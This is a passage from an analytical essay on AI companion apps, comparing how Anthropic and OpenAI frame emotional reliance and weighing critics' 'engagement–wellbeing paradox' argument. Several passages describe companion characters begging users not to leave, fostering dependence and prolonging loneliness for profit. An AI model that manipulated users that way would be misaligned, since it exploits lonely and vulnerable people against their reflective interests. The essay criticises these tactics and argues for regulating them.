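Anthropic relies more on judgement. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, it tells Claude not to encourage excessive engagement or reliance when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

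This standard suits the variety of people who use AI for company. It would let the woman who took her medication more reliably with Claude's encouragement carry on, and count against the companion whose user skipped classes to chat. But an auditor can't tell from a log what someone would endorse on reflection. The nearest practical substitute is to ask people later, outside a conversation, whether they are glad they spent the time. OpenAI's commitment is also hard to audit, because somebody has to decide which hours were beneficial, and because it concerns what the company optimises for, which outsiders can't observe directly.

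The companies also differ in how they talk about attachment. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post about OpenAI's approach, predicts that people will "form real emotional connections with ChatGPT". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI now treats emotional reliance as a safety matter and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and that clinicians help define when attachment is unhealthy. Anthropic says that Claude isn't designed for emotional support and connection, but people use it for both, which is presumably why Claude's constitution covers them. Anthropic requires users of its own Claude app to be adults, while OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

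Both documents may do less for users of companion apps than for users of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the whole product. Within its usage policies, Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude give it a persona and change many of its defaults. A companion app could therefore show a payment screen straight after a tearful conversation even if everything the model wrote was proper, so the app needs rules of its own.

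The documents are also statements of intent. OpenAI says the Model Spec is usually written to be zero to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and that the models don't yet follow it perfectly. The company publishes figures on how often they comply.

### Is the business model the real problem?

Muldoon and Parke would probably say that most of these rules treat symptoms. They adapt the term "cruel optimism" from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant, who used it for attachments that promise happiness but get in the way of it. Users of AI companions want relief from loneliness, but the operator makes money from their continued engagement, so it can profit from prolonging the problem it claims to solve. Muldoon and Parke call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox".

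They describe three ways in which this harms people. Constant affirmation makes users want to come back and find it harder to stop. The company has all the power in the relationship, since it can change the character or its price whenever it likes. Time with the companion may also replace time with other people, so that users lose the skills and patience that human relationships require. On this view, an operator that is forbidden to plead with users when they say goodbye will look for another way to keep them, much as Japanese clubs turned tabs into private loans.

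Like an AI company, a professional cuddler earns more from a client who keeps coming back. But if he falls in love with her, she gets the angry phone calls and may have to turn him away at her door. Her own safety therefore gives her a reason to keep him from becoming too attached. An AI company has no comparable reason. Replacing the worker with an AI makes some rules unnecessary, but it also removes a person whose interests partly coincided with the client's.

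The claim about harm is less well supported. Muldoon and Parke base their theory of how these products work on other people's studies, and they accept that the dynamics don't affect every user. If companions generally prolonged loneliness, month-long trials should have begun to show it, but they have mostly found little lasting effect in either direction. A month may be too short, though, and the trials didn't include people who were already in love with a companion. Muldoon and Parke also leave out general-purpose models, because the financial incentives behind them are different. Much AI companionship seems to happen on ChatGPT, so their argument may not apply to a large share of it.

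The usual reply is that adults may choose such services. Robin and Lisa knew what they were buying from their virtual boyfriends, and most of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed thought their AI relationships had done them good. Earp and colleagues accept that the benefits could substantially outweigh the worries for isolated or socially anxious people. Muldoon and Parke answer that loneliness and shrinking public services shape these choices. They may well be right, but losing one of their few good options doesn't help people, as Li Linlin found when the Chinese companies closed their companion services.

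However, the appeal to choice justifies much less than operators might like. Knox and colleagues distinguish what people want now from what they want on reflection. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but also want to quit. A companion that begs a user to stay serves only what the user wants now. An adult's decision to subscribe doesn't show that he agreed to this, just as a woman's decision to enter a host club doesn't show that she agreed to let her host lie about his debts.

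Some adults will want a clingy or jealous partner even on reflection, and there is no strong reason to forbid it. The operator could offer jealousy as a setting that is off by default, on a plain screen where the character can't comment on the choice. The user could switch it off there at any time. Even with jealousy on, the character would have to keep money out of its quarrels.

Muldoon and Parke's objection is most useful as a reason to regulate how operators earn money, as well as what their characters say. An operator that charged a flat fee and carried no adverts would gain little from keeping a subscriber up late. It would still want him to renew next month, as a cuddler does, so it might try to make him dependent. But a rule about goodbyes is easier to enforce on a company that doesn't lose money when a user logs off.
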